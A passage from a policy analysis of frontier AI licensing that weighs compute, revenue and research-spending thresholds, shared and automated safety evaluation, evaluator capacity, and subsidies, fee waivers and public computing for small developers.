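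Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies according to their research spending. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that frontier companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to revise the trigger less often. Many of the dangers also come from the company as a whole. For example, a rival state might steal a training method, a disloyal employee might sabotage a security system, or dozens of small models might together do something none could do alone. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, because their products change quickly and an unsafe process can make a safe product risky overnight.

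A threshold based on a developer's research spending is a better fit for most of the duties in Anthropic's framework, such as risk reports covering all of a developer's models. It also spares small firms, since it applies only to companies that spend $1 billion a year on research, and they can afford the middle conditions. The drawback is that the law exempts all other developers, whatever they build.

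A capability test would target the danger directly, and Anthropic says introducing one may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. But nobody can apply such a test reliably before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also see a perverse incentive, because developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one subjects them to heavy duties.

The next table applies four of these rules to invented developers. The California column refers to its heavier duties.

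| Developer | EU AI Act | California | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory: 10^27 FLOP, $40 billion revenue, $20 billion research | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Challenger with no product: 5 × 10^25 FLOP, no revenue, $1.2 billion research | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Fast-growing application company: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million revenue, $200 million research | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
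| Mid-sized open-weight laboratory: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $80 million revenue, $250 million research | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Very efficient laboratory: 8 × 10^24 FLOP, $80 million revenue, $250 million research | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Anthropic's combination gives the most sensible results in the middle rows. It covers the challenger, which a revenue test alone would miss, and exempts the mid-sized laboratory, which a compute threshold alone would include. None of the four handles the last row well.

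### When computing gets cheaper

Appenzeller argues in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that a law setting any numerical threshold today is "just a time bomb." He says that chips have become a thousand times faster in ten years and that a hobbyist will eventually be able to cross any compute threshold at home.

That day is a long way off for 10^25 FLOP. One Nvidia B200 running at 40% of its peak would need about 350 years to reach it. Among the chips compared earlier, peak speed rose 18-fold between 2017 and 2024, a rate of about 60-fold per decade, well short of a thousandfold. Appenzeller's figure for the H100 is its peak with less precise numbers, which makes the growth look faster. If the slower rate continued, a chip announced in 2034 would still need nearly six years.

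Start-ups that rent their chips will reach the compute threshold much sooner, since a 10^25 FLOP run could cost as little as $2.5 million in five years. By then, a threshold based on compute alone would cover firms that could not afford the middle conditions.

The simplest way to keep a compute threshold from covering cheaper models as prices fall is to add a minimum training cost in dollars. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, originally used only a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Legislators later added a requirement that the computing for the model cost at least $100 million. A 10^26 run costs about $140 million at the rates used earlier. With prices falling 27% a year, it would cost less than $100 million after about 13 months, and the law would no longer cover it. But the dollar test would have the same weaknesses as any training-cost threshold, above all the difficulty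 of deciding whose spending counts.

A threshold based on company size also spares smaller developers, and it limits the burden on the companies it covers. The middle conditions would cost at most 5.4% of revenue for a company whose revenue had just reached $500 million, and at most 2.7% of the research budget for one whose research budget had just reached $1 billion. At $100 million in revenue, the threshold California first considered for SB 53, they would cost 27% of revenue. At Colorado's $5 million threshold, they would cost more than five times the company's revenue.

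Staffing can also be a constraint. Appenzeller and his colleague Matt Perault mention a company whose revenue reached a rate of $500 million a year after about 15 months, with a small staff. The middle conditions assume about 49 employees for documents, testing, monitoring and security. A company of 60 could pay them out of that revenue but would have to almost double in size to employ them. It would need time more than money, and a law could delay the full duties until a year after it crossed the threshold. The SEC has proposed a similar delay, under which a listed company would count as large only after two years above its threshold.

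Regulators could also update the thresholds. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission adjust its compute threshold. California's legislators, however, removed a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even a competent regulator could keep a compute threshold useful, because the relation between training compute and capability keeps changing. Updating a revenue or spending threshold requires less technical judgement.

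### Staying small, or seeming to

The best-known measurement of how firms stay small to avoid rules comes from France, where many labour rules apply once a firm has 50 employees. Among other things, the firm must then set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a more complex procedure for large redundancies.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. More than twice as many firms reported 49 employees as reported 50, the size at which additional rules apply. The researchers analyzed this bunching with a model in which more talented managers run larger firms. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on wages.

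In the main estimate, the French economy lost 3.4% of national income because productive firms stayed too small and wages did not fall enough to keep everyone in work. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 0.7%. Workers lost most, and small exempt firms gained. Some firms may only appear to stay below the threshold, because the figures come from their own tax returns and a firm with 52 staff has a reason to report 49.

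AI developers have less reason to stop growing at a revenue threshold than slower-growing companies do. Suppose a company with $500 million in annual revenue keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar as profit, and crossing the threshold costs it $27 million a year. It would need another $67.5 million in annual revenue to recover that cost. A French manufacturer might take years to grow that much, but an AI company whose revenue doubles every year would do it in a little over two months. If half the duties began at $500 million and the rest at $1 billion, the company would need only about $34 million in extra revenue to recover the cost of each step, so it would have even less reason to stop growing. Fines that grow with revenue, as Anthropic proposes, create no jump in costs.

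Compute thresholds are much easier to avoid. A developer that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can stop at 9.9 × 10^24 and give up only a tenth of its planned training compute. It can make up some of the difference by running the model for longer on each query. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit the counting rules to stay under the threshold, and regulators to respond with audits that cost both sides money without improving safety. Training compute is also harder to audit than the employee counts used in France, because an inspector would have to decide which experiments belonged to which model.

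Firms can also split to stay under a revenue threshold. A founder could put training in one company and sales in another, so that the company with the model has no revenue. SB 53 prevents this between affiliates by counting their revenue together. Splits between independent firms are harder to prevent, such as when a start-up hires a contractor to do its training. Appenzeller and Perault expect this kind of outsourcing wherever a law sets a threshold on training costs.

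### Dangerous models from exempt developers

Every exemption is based on the assumption that small developers can't build very dangerous models, or at least can't yet. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it conceded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might miss some powerful models. DeepSeek-V3 took less training compute than any threshold in the first table. MiniMax's and Z.ai's research computing cost only a fraction of the $1 billion that would bring them under Anthropic's framework.

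Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which gives a rough idea of how far exempt developers trail covered ones. The comparison is imperfect because some open-weight developers belong to very large companies that a revenue test would cover. Still, if a covered laboratory's model became able to break into well-defended networks, an exempt developer might release an equally capable open-weight model about half a year later, and nobody could withdraw it.

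In half a year, software companies could use the leading model to find and repair many of the weaknesses that the later one would exploit. Biological defences such as disease surveillance and stockpiles take years to build, according to Anthropic's framework. A licence with exemptions therefore protects better against cyberattacks than against engineered pathogens.

A fixed compute threshold also exempts increasingly dangerous models as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, roughly the rate researchers at Epoch AI estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. A capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 10^26 after 27 months and about 10^25 after 53. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would spare more start-ups, but an exempt developer could then train a model with that capability more than two years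 sooner. Raising it to 10^27, the level Sacks associates with the frontier, would let an exempt developer train one almost immediately.

Whether Sacks is right about the threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous. Most cyber risks come from a model being ahead of everyone's defences, so the threshold for them should rise with the frontier, and a model that led the field three years ago would no longer need a licence. Most biological risks come from a fixed ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a pathogen, and a model with that ability is as dangerous from a start-up in 2030 as from OpenAI today. A single threshold therefore can't be right for both kinds of risk.

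Legislators could exempt small developers from only some duties. Twice-yearly risk reports and embedded evaluators make little sense for a laboratory with one model and 30 staff. A test for dangerous biological abilities would still make sense, and running it might cost about $100,000 in computing if the regulator supplied the test. The law could require it of every developer above a low compute threshold, which would also remove the incentive to avoid looking for such abilities. American law similarly exempts small listed companies from an outside audit of their financial controls but still requires them to assess those controls themselves.

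Most small developers' models would pass such a test, leaving the developers with few further duties. A developer whose model failed would have to secure it against theft, which is the most expensive of the middle conditions, and cancel any planned release of the weights. An exemption could remove both requirements, but it would leave a dangerous model open to anyone who wanted it.

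## Can shared evaluation and automated compliance lower the cost?

A regulator can spare small developers most of the cost of safety testing by building each test once and letting every developer use it. Designing a test costs the same however many models it is used on. Suppose a full suite of tests costs $10 million to build and $0.5 million to run on one model. If 20 developers each build a suite and test one model, they pay $210 million in total, or $10.5 million each. If they share one suite, they pay $20 million in total, or $1 million each.

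With n developers, each pays $10 million divided by n, plus $0.5 million. Five developers would pay $2.5 million each, and a hundred would pay $0.6 million each. Sharing therefore saves the most when a law covers many developers, but a high threshold leaves only a few to split the cost. A challenger that became the sixth covered developer would pay about $2.2 million.

Sharing also has a safety drawback. If the shared suite misses a danger, that danger goes undetected in all 20 models, whereas 20 separate suites would probably not all have the same gap.

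### One test, thirty models

A shared test of this kind already exists for chemistry. Scale AI built the test, DualChem, with the American government's AI testing centre and has run it on roughly 30 leading models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Models typically got about half of them right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

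Scale keeps the questions secret because a model trained on a test can score well or badly for the wrong reasons. An evaluator therefore has to run a shared suite, or at least control access to it, rather than let developers download it freely. If one developer leaks the questions, all 20 may need a new suite.

Building such tests is also slow. Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025 and published DualChem, their first benchmark, 20 months later. DualChem covers chemical weapons, which aren't among the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, so a licence based on that framework would need other tests.

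### Public testers and non-profits

The government's partner on DualChem is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISSI has agreements to test those three companies' models in classified environments. *US to evaluate upcoming models* adds that the companies agreed to supply versions of their models with few or no safeguards, and that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024. The centre has also compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, using nine public benchmarks and one of its own.

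CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year would cover the hypothetical suite and nothing else. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has been asked to report informally to a White House office. Officials finished the government's voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Start-ups need a published framework because, unlike large laboratories, they can't ask contacts in government what the testers want.

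A House committee approved a bill in June that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a separate platform that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

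Britain spends about eight times as much. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director (Beaumont, 2025). AISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with Cohere, a much smaller Canadian company. It also lists more than £15 million in research grants.

Access to a foreign evaluator is less dependable, though. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, then dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

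The British institute gives away some of its software, including Inspect, a program for running tests, and ControlArena, for experiments on keeping AI agents under control. Beaumont says governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools. A small developer that uses them doesn't have to write its own testing software, but it still has to find a virologist to write the questions.

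Non-profits supply some of that expertise. SecureBio and its partners built a 322-question virology test, and developers including Anthropic and xAI have reported results on it. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, received about $17 million from philanthropic donors in 2024. It doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, which protects its independence but limits how many it can do.

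### Should evaluators compete?

A government could instead license private companies to do the testing. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed such "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses evaluators whose methods achieve it. Each developer must hire one of them, and the evaluators compete for its business. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* offers this as an alternative to testing by a government agency.

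Competition among evaluators should make them faster and cheaper, but it can duplicate the costs that sharing was meant to save. The table continues the earlier example of 20 developers with one model each.

| Arrangement | Suites built | Total cost | Cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer builds its own suite | 20 | $210 million | $10.5 million |
| Four competing evaluators each build one | 4 | $50 million | $2.5 million |
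| All evaluators use one suite | 1 | $20 million | $1 million |

Four suites might be worth the extra $30 million, since they are less likely to all miss the same problem. A cheaper compromise would have a public body build the main suite and private evaluators compete at running it.

The larger problem is that a developer would have an incentive to hire the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic suggests several options for addressing this. An agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they argue in public, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Developers could also pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. An evaluator would then gain no business by pleasing the company it was reviewing.

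These remedies weaken the market that Amodei describes, because an evaluator that gets its clients by lottery has little reason to be fast or cheap. A start-up with an unusual model might also get an evaluator with no experience of similar models. But the start-up would no longer have to compete with large laboratories for the best evaluators, which might otherwise prefer clients with more work to offer.

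A common fund could also shift evaluation costs from small developers to large ones. For example, if five large developers each spent $20 billion a year on research and 15 small ones each spent $200 million, an equal split of a $20 million evaluation bill would come to $1 million each. If they paid in proportion to research spending, each large developer would pay about $3.9 million and each small one about $39,000. Anthropic proposes the fund to keep evaluators independent and doesn't say how to divide the contributions, but the division could matter more to small developers than anything else about the fund.

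### Evaluators who don't exist yet

OpenAI's plan, released eight days before Anthropic's framework, would require yearly outside audits and, eventually, a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released. Khan's (2026) provision-by-provision critique of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the duties it lists are really a sequence, in which the most important ones depend on test methods and qualified auditors that don't yet exist. For two of the dangers the plan covers, loss of control and AI that improves itself, researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the risk.

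Her criticism also applies to Anthropic's framework, though less strongly. Anthropic admits the shortage and proposes public money for new evaluators, but it would still require developers to hire an evaluator within six months of the law's passage, less than a third of the time DualChem took.

OpenAI promises that its plan will not create unnecessary barriers for start-ups. Khan replies that the plan's audits and evaluations would still be a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier, and that the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. The plan does not settle either question.

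She also questions the need for private evaluators. The federal government uses private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many for officials to handle, but it could test frontier models itself because only about five laboratories make them. At the earlier estimate of $360,000 in expert time per review, two reviews a year for each of five laboratories would cost $3.6 million. Khan thinks that even with about $100 million a year, the sum she says a draft House bill implies, the centre would find it harder to hire experts than to pay for computing. Government testing suits a narrow law well, but it would be less suitable for a licence covering dozens of smaller developers because the workload would grow much faster than the number of people able to do it.

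### Who waits when evaluators are scarce?

Queues grow slowly at first and then very quickly as an evaluator runs out of spare time. An evaluator with one team, whose reviews take two weeks on average, can complete about 26 a year. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others. If the team is busy for a fraction r of the time, the average wait before a review starts is r/(1 − r) times the average length of a review.

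| Share of time the team is busy | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 weeks |
| 80% | 8 weeks |
| 90% | 18 weeks |
| 95% | 38 weeks |

If one team is busy 90% of the time, adding a second would cut the average wait from 18 weeks to under four days. A second team of 12 people would cost $4.8 million a year, or about $200,000 for each of the 23 reviews. The start-up in the earlier example lost $10.5 million in revenue from a three-month delay. Spare evaluation capacity may therefore save everyone money, even if the teams are idle about half the time.

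Nobody seems to have published figures on whether small AI developers wait longer than large ones. Any difference would depend largely on the order in which requests are handled. Suppose half the requests came from leading laboratories and the single team in the 90% row always took those first. The leaders would wait about three weeks on average, and everyone else about 33. A regulator could reasonably choose that order, because the leaders' models are usually the most dangerous. First come, first served would give everyone the same average wait of 18 weeks, but that delay would still hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten.

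Leading developers would also benefit from their existing agreements with government testers. Stern's work on medical devices suggests that reviews go faster once both sides know what evidence is enough.

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government missed its deadline for evaluating it. A small developer would then know its longest possible wait, but, as Khan points out, the public would lose the protection of a completed evaluation when the evaluator was most overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. The cheap first test of dangerous abilities suggested earlier would also let most small developers leave the queue early.

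### What each developer still has to pay for

A shared suite produces a score, but a thorough evaluation takes more work on each model. Testers have to try different instructions and tools to bring out the model's full ability, and examine its failures. They also have to attack the developer's safeguards. When the British institute did this with OpenAI and Anthropic, it found dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse, according to Beaumont. Someone would have to repeat that work for every developer with different safeguards.

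Trials with human volunteers fall in between. Running the earlier 100-person trial separately for ten models would take 1,000 volunteers and cost $3 million. If all ten trials ran at the same time, they could share one comparison group of 50 people with access only to the internet. The ten trials would then need 550 volunteers, at a cost of $1.65 million.

Security is the hardest condition to share, because even a developer that rents a guarded data centre has to control its own staff's access. Two companies can share an embedded evaluator only if the evaluator works part-time at each.

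The middle set of licence conditions costs about $27 million a year, including $4.8 million for 12 people who design and run dangerous-capability tests. If 20 developers shared such a team, each would pay $240,000, and the total for each would fall to about $23 million. For MiniMax, this would reduce the cost from 19% of its research computing budget to 16%. Shared evaluation is well worth having, but security makes up more than half the cost of the middle conditions.

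### Letting AI do the paperwork

About $20 million of the middle total is salaries for 49 people, and AI could do some of their work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that automating compliance changes the usual trade-off between safety rules and innovation. The two legal scholars say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, and O'Keefe contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*.

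They expect AI agents to do a growing share of computer-based compliance work. The technical work includes attacking a model to find its flaws, running standard tests, watching for incidents and handling parts of cybersecurity. Agents could also follow changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, draft required reports, train staff and answer the regulator's letters.

Falling costs help only if they fall before the duty begins. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an *automatability trigger*, a clause that delays a legal duty until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported certain model weights without permission. It would cover a model if training took more than $10 million of computing and the model could greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Checking the second condition now takes human experts.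 The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which:

- could tell whether the law covered a model, wrongly flagging at most 1% of harmless models and missing at most 1% of dangerous ones;
- was available to every affected firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

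The figures are placeholders, but $10,000 would be one-fortieth of the middle estimate of $400,000 per model for computing and volunteers. Unlike a size threshold, the trigger would limit what every covered firm pays for the check. It would also give software companies reason to expect demand.

The accuracy condition may be the hardest to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, it would have to catch about 300 dangerous models in a row. Nobody has 300 independent models known to help beginners make pathogens, and confirming each with a $300,000 trial would cost $90 million. The Secretary would have to rely on judgement, or the law might never take effect. Also, if one model in 100 is dangerous, a test that misses 1% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag about as many harmless models as dangerous ones, so a small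 developer would need a quick way to appeal.

O'Keefe and Frazier concede other limits. AI agents can't guard a building, and some tests need people by design. Software can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law. Officials may find it hard to measure how much an AI tool saves, and harder to predict how much each firm would save. Someone could also misuse an automated pathogen test to train a model to pass it. Most seriously, a dangerous ability might arrive before a tool that can detect it cheaply, and the trigger would then keep the law from taking effect when it was most needed.

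A regulator could also treat proper use of an approved compliance tool as evidence that a firm obeyed the law, which would reduce legal uncertainty for small firms. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny that protection to firms that gave the tool misleading information.

### Would small developers gain most?

The next table starts from the middle total, shares the test team among 20 developers, and then assumes that AI halves the remaining salary bill. It excludes the cost of the AI.

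| Conditions | Cost a year | Share of MiniMax's research computing | Well-funded challenger ($1 billion) | Anthropic ($20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle conditions | $27 million | 19% | 2.7% | 0.14% |
| With a shared test team | $23 million | 16% | 2.3% | 0.11% |
| And half the remaining salaries | $15 million | 11% | 1.5% | 0.08% |

MiniMax saves by far the most relative to its budget, and the saving could determine whether a developer of its size enters the market. Its costs as a share of budget would still be about 140 times Anthropic's, because both companies' costs fall by the same amount. Large laboratories might save more in dollars, since they have more compliance staff to replace and more engineers to build the tools.

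Small developers might also have to buy those tools from their competitors. If the best compliance software runs on a leading laboratory's model, that laboratory could charge rivals a high price or learn about their security while checking it. The government could also restrict access to the model, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators approve such tools only if several vendors offer them, and that firms building them get early access to restricted models. A small developer could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. That model being half a year behind the frontier would hardly matter for drafting a risk report, but it could matter a great deal for finding network weaknesses before an attacker with a newer model does.

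## Can subsidies, fee waivers or reserved compute offset the cost?

Even with shared tests and automated paperwork, a licence would take about a tenth of the research computing budget of a developer like MiniMax. A government that wanted such developers in the market could pay part of the bill. The sum depends on the yearly fixed compliance cost F, the developer's training budget B (here all its research computing for a year), and the largest share t of that budget that it can spend on compliance and stay in business. The developer can pay tB itself, so it needs a subsidy of

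F − tB,

or nothing if tB is at least as large as F.

Suppose F is $25 million, slightly less than the middle total, and t is 5%. A developer with a $20 million training budget can pay $1 million and needs a subsidy of $24 million, which is more than its whole budget. A challenger with a $500 million budget can pay the full $25 million and needs no subsidy. But nobody has measured t, and the subsidy needed is sensitive to it. The last column of the table sets F at $15 million, roughly the middle total after shared testing and automation.

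| Training budget | F = $25 million, t = 5% | F = $25 million, t = 1% | F = $15 million, t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $24 million | $24.8 million | $14 million |
| $141 million (MiniMax) | $18 million | $23.6 million | $8 million |
| $216 million (Z.ai) | $14.2 million | $22.8 million | $4.2 million |
| $500 million | None | $20 million | None |

The developer in the first row could afford a 10^25 FLOP run, which costs about $14 million, so a low compute threshold might well cover it. Lighter duties would make more sense for it than a subsidy larger than its budget, unless its model turned out to be dangerous. Subsidies are more plausible for developers like MiniMax and Z.ai. Cutting F first is especially worthwhile for them because every dollar saved comes off the subsidy. A 40% cut in F would reduce the subsidy MiniMax needs by more than half.

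The state should probably base F on a standard cost rather than on each developer's actual bills. If it paid whatever part of those bills exceeded tB, a developer would have no reason to look for a cheaper evaluator, and evaluators would have little reason to keep prices down.

### What the FDA charges small companies

Drug and device regulators have charged small companies less for applications for decades. The table gives the fees for the year to September 2027, from the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* and *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

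| Fee | Standard | Small company | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, with clinical data | $4,600,753 | Nothing for its first application | Fewer than 500 employees |
| High-risk device | $636,732 | $159,183, or nothing for its first application | Revenue up to $100 million, or $30 million for the waiver |
| Device equivalent to one already on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 | Revenue up to $100 million |
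| Yearly registration of a device maker | $13,785 | Nothing | Revenue up to $1 million, and financial hardship |

The limits cover a company together with its affiliates, meaning businesses that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A small company pays the normal fees after its first drug application, according to the FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business*. Almost no company can get the relief in the last row. According to the FDA's *Reduced or Waived Medical Device User Fees*, a company must have paid the fee in an earlier year, which rules out newcomers, and the only proof of hardship the agency currently recognises is active bankruptcy.

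Many companies use the drug waiver. From 2019 to 2025 the FDA granted small-business waivers equivalent to 126 full applications, or 14% of the total, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. (An application without clinical data counts as half.) Drugs for rare diseases, which are exempt whatever the company's size, made up another 37%. Among device makers, small companies were 51% of those applying in 2025 to sell a device equivalent to an existing one, and 81% of those using a route for new kinds of lower-risk device, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

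These figures don't show that entry rose, because they don't include how many companies would have applied at full price. Most drug companies probably would have applied anyway. By the time a company applies, it has already paid for its trials, and a waiver doesn't reduce that cost. The $4.6 million fee is 2.7% of $173 million, the lowest estimate given earlier for developing one successful drug. The discount on a high-risk device is worth about $478,000, or 0.6% of the $75 million that young companies reported spending to get one approved.

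A fee waiver for an AI licence would also cover only part of the cost. If the regulator charged $1 million per application, waiving the fee would still leave a small developer with $25 million in other compliance costs.

### Tax credits for rare diseases

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 went further by subsidising the trials themselves. It covers drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, which companies had neglected because they expected few sales. The act gave companies a tax credit worth half the cost of human trials, which Congress cut to a quarter from 2018. It also gave them seven years in which the FDA would not approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease.

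*Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin, 2008) compared the number of new trials before and after the act. Trials for the more common rare diseases rose and stayed higher, but for the rarest diseases the increase was temporary. The credit reduced the cost of a trial, but the rarest diseases had too few patients to make a drug profitable. Yin counted trials rather than companies, so this is better evidence of new projects than of new firms. Some of the increase may also have come from the seven years of protection.

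A tax credit is a poor way to help a start-up, because a company with no profit owes no tax. If a start-up spends $40 million on qualifying trials, it earns a $10 million credit, which it can carry forward for up to 20 years. If it uses the credit after ten years and its investors want a 10.5% annual return, the credit is worth about $3.7 million to them today. AI challengers that lose money for years would have the same problem. They would need a grant, or a credit that the government pays in cash when no tax is due.

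### Fees from large developers

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, sets out a detailed licensing scheme for frontier AI based on US aircraft certification. A developer planning to train a model above a compute threshold, tentatively 10^26 FLOP, would need permission before training and again before release. Salvador suggests that the regulator could charge applicants fees, as the FDA does, and use some of the money to subsidise small firms and new entrants. He doesn't say how to divide the fees, but the plan works only if large developers pay most of them, because otherwise small developers would be funding their own subsidy.

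The FDA already does this on a modest scale by setting its fees to raise a target sum, so companies that pay also cover those that don't. In 2025 application fees raised $293 million from the equivalent of 68 full applications, or about $4.3 million each. If the 51 that were charged nothing had also been charged, a fee of about $2.5 million would have raised the same amount. New York's AI law likewise charges only large developers for the cost of running its scheme.

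Salvador sorts the difficulties of licensing into shallow, blurry and deep ones, and considers the burden on entrants shallow. The scheme is meant for the largest projects of the largest firms, so he expects few small firms to need a licence, though he thinks newcomers may be more common. Some newcomers are well funded, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which he mentions and which investors valued at $24 billion in 2024. For the rest, he thinks subsidies and closer involvement by the regulator would be enough. The regulator's involvement could matter as much as the money, because Rogers's work on medical devices suggests that inexperience with a regulator is a separate obstacle from lack of funds.

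The arithmetic supports him as long as there are few recipients. Ten developers of MiniMax's size would need a total of $180 million a year. If five laboratories that each spend $20 billion on research computing split the bill, each would pay $36 million, or 0.2% of that spending. With a hundred such developers, each laboratory would pay $360 million, or 1.8%, and would have a strong reason to lobby against the charge.

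Whether the number of firms needing a subsidy stays small depends on the compute threshold, which Salvador calls a deep challenge to set. He cites a forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as one at his threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the regulator lowered the threshold to keep covering such models, many more firms would need a licence, and many of them would need a subsidy. His confidence about entrants therefore depends on solving a problem that he thinks nobody has solved. He also warns that fees can make a regulator too attentive to the companies that pay them.

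### Reserving part of a compute cap

If the state capped the country's total AI computing, it could reserve part of the total for entrants, which would help them without direct payments. In the earlier example, with a cap of 10^28 FLOP and a total margin of $50 billion a year, a developer needed at least 1% of the total computing to cover its fixed costs of $500 million. Reserving 5% would therefore support five entrants with 10^26 FLOP each. If ten entrants shared the 5% equally, none could cover its fixed costs, because each would earn only $250 million.

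The reserve would cost incumbents $2.5 billion a year in lost margin, far more than compliance requires. An extra 0.05% of the total would earn an entrant $25 million, enough to pay for the licence. But an allowance only permits the entrant to use chips. It still has to rent them, at about $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, and find customers. Scarce computing power goes unused if it can't. If entrants are allowed to lease their allowances to large laboratories, some companies will enter just to collect the rent.

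Support meant for small companies can go to firms that later fail or to firms that large companies control, and American regulators have seen both in sales of radio spectrum. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission held an auction open only to smaller companies. The largest winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion, to be paid in instalments, but it filed for bankruptcy in 1998, and much of its spectrum sat idle during years of litigation. In a 2015 auction, two small companies claimed $3.3 billion in discounts. The commission refused because it judged that Dish Network, a large satellite television company that owned 85% of each, controlled them.

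An AI regulator could avoid some of this by taking back any allowance an entrant leaves unused for a year and by banning leases to incumbents. It could also move each entrant into the general pool after a few years, which would free its reserved share for the next entrant.

### Public computing

Governments can also give developers computing power directly. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models that government agencies and companies contribute. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it has served about 900 teams.

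In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to turn the NAIRR pilot into a lasting service. The NSF's terms, set out in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bar spending any of that money on buying or running the computers that researchers use. The House science committee has passed a bill to make the programme permanent (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026), and four senators introduced their own version in April (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*).

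The NAIRR pilot is tiny by frontier standards. An early estimate in CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put its capacity at about 5,000 H100 chips and the computing it had allocated at roughly 3.2 × 10^24 operations. That total, shared among all the projects, is about what DeepSeek used to train V3. The cloud company Voltage Park later promised a million H100 hours, according to the NSF. Those hours would cost about $2 million to rent, and a single 10^25 FLOP training run needs seven times as many. Start-ups can apply only if they already have federal grants, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, and awards last 12 months.

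California's equivalent, CalCompute, doesn't exist yet. SB 53 calls for a 14-person group to design a public cloud, preferably within the University of California, and to report on its cost by 1 January 2027. But the state can't appoint the group until the legislature provides money, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which is campaigning for the funds. The state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no report as of August 2026.

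Even a much larger programme would help with compliance only indirectly. Free computing doesn't reduce F, though a developer that saves $10 million on chips can spend it on security staff. A public data centre that met the licence's security conditions would help more, because security is over half of the middle total. Neither programme is intended to meet those conditions. The NSF wants its operations centre to set security requirements while emphasising openness in research, which is very different from guarding model weights against organised criminals.

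### Whom to pay, and for how long

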